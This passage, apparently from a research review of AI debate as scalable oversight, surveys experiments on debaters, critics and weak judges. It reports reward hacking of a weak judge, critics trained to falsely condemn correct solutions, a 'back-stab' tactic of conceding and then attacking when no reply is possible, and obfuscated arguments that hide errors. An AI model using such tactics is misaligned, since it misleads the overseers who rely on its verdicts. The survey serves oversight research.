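The debaters changed most visibly in how much they quoted. Speeches by the final debater contained 96% more quoted words than speeches by the imitation model. The consultants quoted 70% less, although that change was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

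One sample debate concerns a story about a man rehearsing a proposal in a society that has temporary marriages. The debaters argue over whether he wants his girlfriend to live with him for a while or marry him forever. Llama without any debate training opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and quotes nothing. The imitation model, defending the temporary arrangement, quotes the line "Will you be provisionally mine?" and later repeats the same few sentences until it runs out of space. The final model quotes the fuller speech, including "Temporarily, I'm madly in love with you," so a judge who can't read the story learns more from it.

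But its opponent, another copy of the same model, pads both of its speeches with a long quoted passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door. The passage is irrelevant to the question but still adds to the count of quoted words, so a higher count doesn't always mean more evidence.

The replies are worse. In the same debate, the first debater accuses its opponent of using a quotation that is not in the text, then quotes the same sentence itself. It had already made the accusation in its opening speech, before it could have seen anything the opponent wrote. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the replies made no difference because the debaters refuted each other badly or because the judge ignored good refutations, but this transcript suggests the debaters were at fault.

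The judge's strength may also have made replies less useful. GPT-4-Turbo is much more capable than Llama 3 8B and could probably recognize many weak arguments without help. In later training experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), an extra rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker.

To check whether the models had only learned what persuades one judge, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Across the different versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters' methods therefore seem to carry over to other judges better than the consultants' methods do. However, both judges were OpenAI models and may share some weaknesses.

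### What assigned answers can measure

Assigning the answers ensures that the debaters disagree on every question and that the judge can't gain anything by trusting debaters in general. It also limits what the experiment can show about the debaters. Nobody measured Llama's own answer accuracy after training, so the experiment shows that debate training helped the judge, but not whether Llama became more truthful or better at answering questions about stories.

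Both speeches in each preference pair defend the same answer, so training never favours a true answer over a false one. The model learns to argue better for whichever answer it receives, and about half of its practice is in defending wrong answers. The judge benefits because this practice helps the side with the right answer more than the other side. Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with best-of-N. The presumable reason is that these stories contain better quotations for the right answer.

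The goal of the 2018 proposal was a model that answers honestly without a debate. Training such a model requires a setup in which it chooses its own answers and gets less reward for wrong ones. A judge that is right 77% of the time could provide this reward, and in later experiments researchers trained proposers that give their own answers.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater with the wrong answer may believe it rather than be lying, and could then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth. That must have happened in the New York experiment, because on the harder questions in the table the model would have chosen the wrong answer itself. The debater with the right answer was therefore arguing against its own judgement, but the judge still chose correctly in 65.7% of those debates. A judge can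 apparently correct some of a model's mistakes if another copy has to argue the other side.

Debate's advantage is less certain when models choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues (2024) estimated this by selecting the debates and consultancies in which a model happened to be defending the answer it would have given on its own. When that answer was wrong, weak judges rejected it much more often after a debate than after a consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right answers. Overall, the judges were more accurate with the consultant on tasks with a hidden article, and about equally accurate with either format on the other tasks. If a model is usually right, believing it is a good policy, and an opponent can talk the judge out of correct answers as well as wrong ones.

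### What hiding the story contributes

Hiding the story from the judge makes the debaters relative experts, even if they are less capable models. This is convenient for research, but it means the judge lacks facts more than skill. The imitation model could read the whole story, yet it picked the right answer only 66% of the time when free to choose. The judge was right in 77% of debates without reading the story. The imitation model had practised defending answers rather than choosing them, so it might have done better with other training. The judge probably did much of the reasoning in this experiment, using evidence that the debaters supplied.

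Debate is then partly a way to send the judge the relevant parts of a text, and the 4-point gain may come as much from longer quotations as from better arguments. But the amount of text revealed isn't the whole explanation. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with human debaters, who revealed 3.5% of the story on average, than with human consultants, who revealed 5.8%. An opponent makes it harder to leave out the decisive passage. Researchers could separate the effects of quotations and arguments by showing the judge only the debater's quotations from before and after training. If accuracy rose by the same 4 points, the arguments would have contributed little to the gain.

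Other experiments suggest that the benefit of debate depends heavily on what the judge doesn't know. Arnesen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which human judges could read the story for a limited time and short debates did not make them more accurate. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when no text is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

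The hidden-story design also relies on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran an experiment in which a single model learned to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. The reward model, which acted as the judge, had nothing to check those arguments against, because it saw neither the story nor verified quotations. The model in training saw so little of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy stayed around 50%.

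When Chandna and colleagues gave both models much more of the story and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. This shows that rewarding convincing arguments can teach a model very little about the truth when neither model has enough information. Because both models got the extra text, the result doesn't show how much the judge's access mattered by itself.

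Verified quotations solve this problem for stories because software can easily detect a false quotation. They help less with a mathematical proof, where the judge may have every line and still not see which step is wrong.

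## When a critic helps a weak judge: tests made without training

When the judge can see an entire computer program or proof, a critic has to contribute skill rather than facts. Researchers can test whether critics do this before paying to train any. Such tests cost less than a training run, and their results are easier to interpret because reinforcement learning has many settings that, if chosen badly, can make a good debate format fail. The tests also work with commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot change.

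### Imitating training by selection

In July 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment published a way to imitate the pressure of training, called nested best-of-N. Earlier best-of-N experiments measured how well a judge chose between two given answers. Here the proposer writes its own solutions, and the team measured answer accuracy. For each question:

1. The proposer writes a pool of solutions, and the critic writes a pool of critiques of each one.
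2. The judge reads a solution with one critique and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no".
3. A best-of-$m$ critic draws $m$ critiques of a solution at random and keeps the one with the lowest score. The solution's value is the average score that results.
4. A best-of-$n$ proposer draws $n$ solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. Answer accuracy is the probability that this solution is right.

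A formula replaces the actual drawing. If a solution ranks $r$-th from the bottom in a pool of $N$, and the same solution can come up more than once, best-of-$n$ picks it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above it, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. The team can therefore use the same pool of text to vary the pressure on each player separately.

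Suppose the proposer has written one right and one wrong solution, and the critic has written two critiques of each. These scores are invented:

| | Judge alone | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Value, best-of-1 critic | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Wrong solution | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Without a critic, the judge scores the wrong solution higher. A best-of-2 proposer picks the higher-scoring solution 75% of the time, so its accuracy is 25%, worse than choosing at random. A best-of-1 critic, which uses either critique with equal probability, narrows the gap between the scores, but the wrong solution still scores higher. A best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging critique 75% of the time. The right solution then scores higher, and accuracy rises to 75%.

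The stronger critic helps here only because the most damaging critique is of the wrong solution. If the critiques of the right solution had scored 0.90 and 0.20, their average would still be 0.55, but the best-of-2 critic would reduce that solution's value to 0.375, and the wrong solution would win again.

### Criticism helped, but selecting the harshest critiques did not

Arcadia Alignment drew its 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs). The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode off, and the main judge was the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B. The team left out questions that Sonnet got right on more than 60% of eight attempts or on almost none.

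Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That takes about 52,500 calls to the debater per question and costs about $500, plus $3 for the judge. At that price, 28 questions cost about $14,000.

When the proposer faced the judge without a critic on the programming problems, going from best-of-1 to best-of-20 raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is reward hacking. On the grid puzzles, the same change raised accuracy by about 20 points. Even a weak judge can be useful for selecting solutions if those it overrates are not mostly wrong.

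Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Replacing the best-of-1 critic with a best-of-10 critic made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles. On Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, which is consistent with the proposer persuading the judge to accept faulty proofs. Selecting the best rebuttals made no clear difference. The pattern was similar on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet got right only some of the time.

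Debate adds text, and a model might do just as well by thinking for longer. As a control, the team had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but debate did better than extra thinking on programming and puzzles, and worse on Lean.

This control matches the length of one exchange, but the method scores each solution against a pool of 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while using the same critiques to find the most damaging one added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Some of the apparent benefit of criticism may therefore come from scoring each solution many times in slightly different contexts. Averaging the judge's score over 50 comments that contain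 no criticism would show how much.

The lack of a visible effect from stronger critics is also only weak evidence that they have none. As selection becomes stricter, the estimates rest on fewer critiques, and the team says its method cannot detect small gains. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually by finding an input that makes the program fail.

One of these problems is to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree with $N$ arms of length $M$. The proposer guessed the formula $NM(NM+N-1)$ because it matched the single worked example. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the end of an arm, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other end. A weak critique tried this case, miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded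 that the formula matched "accidentally again". The judge's score was 0.59. The strongest critique also miscalculated, getting 4, but it concluded that the formula was wrong and brought the score down to 0.

Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but 4 is also wrong. The judge was right to reject the solution, but did so because of a miscalculation. A similar miscalculation could have led it to reject a correct solution, and selecting for low scores favours both kinds of error. On another problem, where even the strongest critic could not find a failing input, selection reduced accuracy.

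### What selection cannot imitate

If one in 10,000 of an untrained model's responses contains a trick that fools the judge, a best-of-10 proposer has about a 0.1% chance of drawing one. A model in reinforcement learning writes far more responses, and once one of them contains the trick, the reward makes the trick more common. Selection also starts afresh with every question, whereas in training all questions update the same parameters. Training therefore favors a phrase that fools the judge on every question much more strongly than one that works only once.

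The team acknowledges that its method cannot reveal such general tricks. It still expects the direction of the results to carry over, because earlier research on reward models found that accuracy changes with reward in a similar way under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning goes further along the curve. It is less clear whether this holds with two players.

Arcadia Alignment's further claim that a format must succeed in a test like this to succeed in training seems too strong. Training might teach a critic to work through small cases correctly, which selection cannot do if the untrained critic never gets them right. These critics also had no room to think before they wrote. They often listed several flaws and then withdrew them, and the team suspects that this made the judge distrust the real flaw when they finally found it. A trained critic could learn to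 leave out the false starts.

### The critic has to be a better judge than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal asked a narrower question: which pairs of models benefit from a critic. They tested code and logic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and added mathematics in an updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The proposer writes a solution, and the critic can agree or disagree with it. Neither model has to defend a view it judges to be false, so the format is closer to a second opinion than to the zero-sum game of 2018. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer without a critic.

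They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct with the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies. A judge who accepts every answer when 60% are right scores only 37.5%.

The table gives macro-F1 in percent. "Answer alone" means that the judge saw the solution with no argument for or against it.

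| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
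| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The puzzles are 120 problems from ARC-AGI-2, and the other rows each cover between 700 and 1,000. Elasky and colleagues count five cases where debate beat consultancy: the first four rows and gpt-oss on maths. But debate beat consultancy in the gpt-oss case only because consultancy made the judge worse, as it did all three judges on maths. With a debate, gpt-oss did no better than with the answer alone. In the first four rows, judges clearly did better with a critic than with the answer alone.

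Macro-F1 has its own bias, because it penalises judges who guess one verdict more often than the other. When half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 50% by accepting half of them and about 40% by accepting 90%. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept answers, so macro-F1 could overstate debate's advantage. Elasky and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. The five gains over consultancy remained on this measure, at 5.8 to 14.3 points.

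The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the strong Qwen pair's advantage on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1, mostly because consultancy improved. Adding a second independent consultant, to match the computation that a critic uses, did not eliminate the advantage.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern on code and puzzles to two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which solving more problems doesn't guarantee. The larger gpt-oss model solved 67.7% of the coding problems and the smaller one 59.0%, yet the larger model classified solutions slightly worse as a critic than the smaller one did as a judge. The weaker Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

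The other condition is that the judge checks the critique. In the successful pairs, the judge did its own verification in 91% to 100% of full debates that ended in a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said. The weaker Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the results can't show which one matters more.

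There is some reason to doubt the second condition. On code and puzzles, the successful judges scored within three points of their critics, about what they would have scored by copying the critic every time. When the critic was wrong, the strong Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of that drop must come from those questions being harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accept what the critic says without checking it.

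If so, a developer could use the critic's opinion as the reward and leave out the judge. A separate judge is useful when the critic may have an incentive to mislead it. An untrained critic that is free to agree has no such incentive, but training with opposed rewards would create one. A gap between critic and judge measured before training may also not last, because training could make the critic better at finding errors or teach it to report errors that aren't there.

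### Why rebuttals matter in some tests and not in others

In the successful pairs on code and puzzles, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, which takes less computation than a critique with rebuttals. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results, where rebuttals helped on two tasks and hurt on a third.

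The critics' instructions probably explain much of the difference. The critics in the Arcadia experiment had to attack every solution and could not concede, so an attack alone was weak evidence that the solution was wrong, and the proposer's reply could show that the attack had failed. A critic that is allowed to agree reveals its opinion immediately. Adversarial training rewards the critic more for attacking, whatever it believes, so the Arcadia set-up resembles that training more closely. Rebuttals did help a weak judge in the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues.

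Human judges may also respond to a debate differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about little-known technologies, such as supersonic airliners, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Model judges started much higher, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though Sonnet's drop could be due to chance.

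The human result is weaker than the increase suggests. The debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, judging from the percentages, and the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point difference between the groups' final scores is only slightly larger than its standard error.

### Looking for the point of disagreement

Both sides of a debate may sound right to a weak judge. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the ordinary debate format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, while Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace it in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. In their format, two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each turn, either model may keep its answer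 or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final verdict.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, keeping only those where exactly one of the two models was right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
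| Stronger of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

Standard debate did no better than picking one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher, but always taking the stronger model's answer would have done better still overall. Resolution beat the stronger model in only one of the two pairs. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, against 64.9% for Kimi alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4%.

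The judge hardly took part. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. This is in effect cooperative debate, and the 62.1% measures how often the models persuaded each other of the truth. In most of the remaining cases they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. With stronger judges, who can make more use of an argument between opponents, standard debate did about three points better than resolution.

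The method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer. Jiang and colleagues did not use it for training, where that assumption would be hard to maintain. If the reward depended on the judge's verdict, and the judge accepted whatever the models agreed on, the models could earn that reward most easily by agreeing quickly.

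## Reinforcement learning on debate with open models

Tests by selection can't show what critics learn when every win changes their parameters. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained open models on debates in which the proposer gave its own answers, unlike the New York debaters, who defended assigned ones. The proposers' answers improved, but the critics learned to persuade the judge to reject correct ones. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as concurrent work with a similar design.

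### Propose, critique, decide

In the two-turn version of the game, the judge reads a solution and one critique. In the four-turn version, the proposer replies to the critique and the critic responds again. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's parameters never change.

Both players were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH. Each speech could run to 768 tokens, and so could the private reasoning before it. Every training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, so 100 steps took 51,200 debates. Wells and colleagues estimate such a run costs about $250.

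They compared debate with two ways of training a proposer without a critic. In consultancy, the proposer chose its own answer and the same judge rewarded it. In the other, the reward came from the answer key. They expected consultancy to work worst and the answer-key reward to work best.

Answer accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than consultancy but worse than the answer key. With the Qwen judge, the methods hardly differed. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

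In the four-turn game, by contrast, judge accuracy fell. With the Llama judge it fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution, whether or not it contained an error. It used harsh, emotive language and called solutions incomplete or below the standard of a full proof. In the four-turn game, it also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call the "back-stab", in which it says in its first speech that the solution seems correct, then declares it wrong in its last, when the proposer can no longer reply.

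They blame two features of the game. First, the critic earns a reward only if the solution is rejected, so an honest critic loses whenever the solution is right. This problem gets worse as training improves the proposer. An honest critic can win half its debates if the proposer is right half the time, but only 10% if the proposer is right 90% of the time. Second, the critic speaks last, so it can make accusations that nobody answers.

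Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a critique is baseless, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would make the game sound or just lead to subtler tricks. In the larger run by Kenton and colleagues, judgment did not get worse once the critics had a word limit.

### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

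A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones even more often. Wells and colleagues scored each proposal against the average reward of the eight proposals for the same question. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the scores don't change.

Suppose that six of the eight solutions are right. These figures are invented:

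| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge accepts a right solution | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that the judge accepts a wrong solution | 40% | 4% |
| **Judge accuracy** | 82.5% | 39% |
| Average reward | 0.775 | 0.16 |
| Advantage of a right solution | +0.125 | +0.04 |
| Advantage of a wrong solution | −0.375 | −0.12 |

Judge accuracy has collapsed, but training still favours right solutions. In general, if a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the judge accepts right ones with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, the average advantage of a right solution is

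$$a - \big(pa + (1-p)b\big) = (1-p)(a-b)$$

The strength of the training signal depends only on the gap between $a$ and $b$. In the example, the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 16, so the signal has become weaker. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the gap would be zero and both players would stop learning. The period in which accuracy rises while verdicts get worse may therefore be temporary.

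Wells and colleagues point out that users would normally see only the proposal, so one could argue that bad verdicts during training are acceptable if the proposals keep improving. This argument is easier to accept for mathematics problems with an answer key. Without one, the developer would see the critic winning nearly every debate and couldn't tell whether the proposals were getting better or worse. Self-play also gives the model that writes the proposals a lot of practice at making false accusations.

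### How far to trust the gain in accuracy

The published curves come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and nobody tested its effect. For these reasons, they decline to claim that debate is better than consultancy and call the results signs of life.

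Kenton and colleagues also object that Wells and colleagues artificially weakened Qwen3-30B by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, which they think was done because the model could already solve most of MATH. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit, as happened when Samanta and colleagues trained models with a limit of 256 tokens. This would help explain why accuracy rose even in consultancy with a weak judge. It could also account for part of debate's lead, because a critic that attacks unfinished solutions gives the proposer a strong incentive to finish. Testing the trained proposers without the limit would show how much of the gain remains.

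A further control uses a critic that is not trained. Wells and colleagues say they are particularly interested in this comparison, and Arcadia Alignment found in its selection tests that optimising the critic added little over prompting it. If a fixed critic produced equally good proposers, a developer could get the benefit of criticism without training a model to make baseless attacks.

### Flaws that neither player can find

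Penalising vague accusations sometimes penalises honest critics who have nothing better to offer. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people, mostly about physics problems such as a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. They had already changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but dishonest debaters could still build long arguments in which a few steps were wrong and nobody, including the debaters themselves, knew which.

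Their recipe for such an argument starts with a claim that may be false. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the claim is true and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts the subclaim, says it supports the claim, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

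A simpler illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime, but no known fast method can find its factors. The dishonest player says that the number is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest player knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, and so has to guess. The dishonest player then divides the chosen range into ten again. After three rounds, the honest player has guessed right every time in only one debate out of a thousand.

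Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest player could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked just like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Two that they laid out had reached about 30 claims before they were half complete. Even if a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 74%.

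The judge then hears one player say that the argument is sound and the other say that it must contain a mistake. The second player may be an honest critic facing an obfuscated argument, or a dishonest one like those that Wells and colleagues trained. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by assuming that players have unlimited computing power and so can always find the mistake.

### A critic that states probabilities

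*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the critic doesn't have to locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
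3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules of the game determine what these probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim. At the end, a human judge decides whether the last, simplest claim is true.

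Alice's reward in each round is

$$w\,s\,(v-p)$$

and Bob's is the negative of it. Here $p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and $s$ is +1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. In most rounds $v$ comes from Bob's new probabilities, so the reward measures whether he is consistent. In the last round $v$ is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, so the reward measures whether he is right. The weight $w$ grows from round to round.

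For example, Bob gives a claim a probability of 30% and Alice says this is too low. She divides the claim into two subclaims that must both hold. Bob considers them independent and gives each 90%, which implies 81% for the claim. Alice gains 0.51 times the weight on average.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's first probability. When Bob's best policy is to be accurate, this reward favours correct answers.

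In the prime-number example, Bob can now say that the number is certainly not prime, and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the smaller factor, with a 10% chance for each. Each of Alice's ten subclaims is then 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which agrees with Bob's first statement. To benefit, Alice would have to know which range contains the factor, and she doesn't, so Bob wins the argument without finding the flaw.

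The same rules remove the reward for condemning every solution. If Bob gives a correct solution a probability near zero, an honest Alice says this is too low and narrows the debate to a step the judge can check. This works only if the judge is reliable on such small steps. If harsh language could still sway the judge there, Bob would do best to predict the judge's mistakes.

### What the theorem requires

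The weak point is an honest argument in which every step is necessary. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, but Bob again says that exactly one is false and he doesn't know which. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little from any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. If an argument has ten subclaims and its conclusion needs all of them, $\rho$ is 10. Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. To overturn that majority, Bob would have to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies. Spreading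 the doubt evenly gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 4.

Under the theorem, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. For any Alice who lies, whether or not her argument is stable, there is a Bob who keeps her expected reward near zero with computing power not much greater than hers. Instability may therefore cause a correct argument to lose, but it doesn't allow a wrong one to win reliably.

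At a depth of three, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 10. Training has to detect a difference that small in a game whose last round alone can be worth up to 1. The computation Bob needs also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof builds this strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so training would have to find a similar strategy by other means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The first version of their paper contained an error in the definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun found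 and corrected. The corrected paper dates from July 2026.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* to other researchers, Barnes replied that it didn't solve the original examples because it excluded long arguments in which errors accumulate. Irving agreed that it should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. He also explained that the two debaters, Alice and Bob, must have similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. The paper suggests software verification for mathematical proofs and this kind of debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

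### A test in which little was learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of this game about the stories in QuALITY. Alice and Bob were separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

The rewards were simpler than in the theory. Bob learned to predict the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. If he gave a probability of $p$ and the verdict was $y$, his penalty was the Brier score, $(y-p)^2$. Alice trained with GRPO, and her reward encouraged her to find subclaims that Bob had misjudged and to reach correct final answers. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, each with three debates per question. Bob's parameters were updated at every iteration and Alice's at every fifth, so Alice had at most 20 updates.

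Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and his Brier score kept fluctuating. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3B and 8B models did no better, and the 8B run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate by a 3B model, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could read the story.

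According to the abstract, the players settled into degenerate strategies that "exploit estimator weaknesses" or carry no information. The results fit uninformative strategies better than exploitation. Alice's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, and a player that had learned to exploit Bob would have received more reward as training went on. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved much the same. Bob's noncommittal probabilities are uninformative, but they look more like a failure to understand the story than a strategy learned in training.

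Guan and Hou say that the result doesn't refute the theory, but they also call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. The evidence for a structural cause is thin. The larger models also failed, which is slight evidence against scale as the explanation, but even an 8B model is small for this task, and all the runs used the same training method and the same noisy judge. Guan and Hou also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary debate, but report no scores for either. If direct training on correct answers had also failed to change the model, the problem would be the training set-up, not the debate game.

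The experiment also didn't meet the conditions of the theorem, which requires that Alice know the answers to her own subclaims, that these support her main claim in a stable way, and that the final judge be reliable. Guan and Hou acknowledge that the decompositions were incoherent and the rewards only weakly related to correctness. They kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. The judge also labelled the subclaims for Bob's training, which gave Bob help that the game is meant to make unnecessary.

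So the result is evidence against this implementation but provides very little evidence about the theory. It would count against the theory if Alice earned more by lying even when she could answer her subclaims, Bob's probabilities were accurate, and the judge was reliable. Guan and Hou are still right about the broader point that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without training ever reaching that equilibrium. The models in the experiment by Wells and colleagues would be better candidates for a second attempt, since they learned quickly from their rewards. Giving their critic Bob's task, with a penalty for undue doubt as well as for undue trust, would test whether the one-sided reward caused its false accusations.

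## Google DeepMind's test of debate against reward hacking

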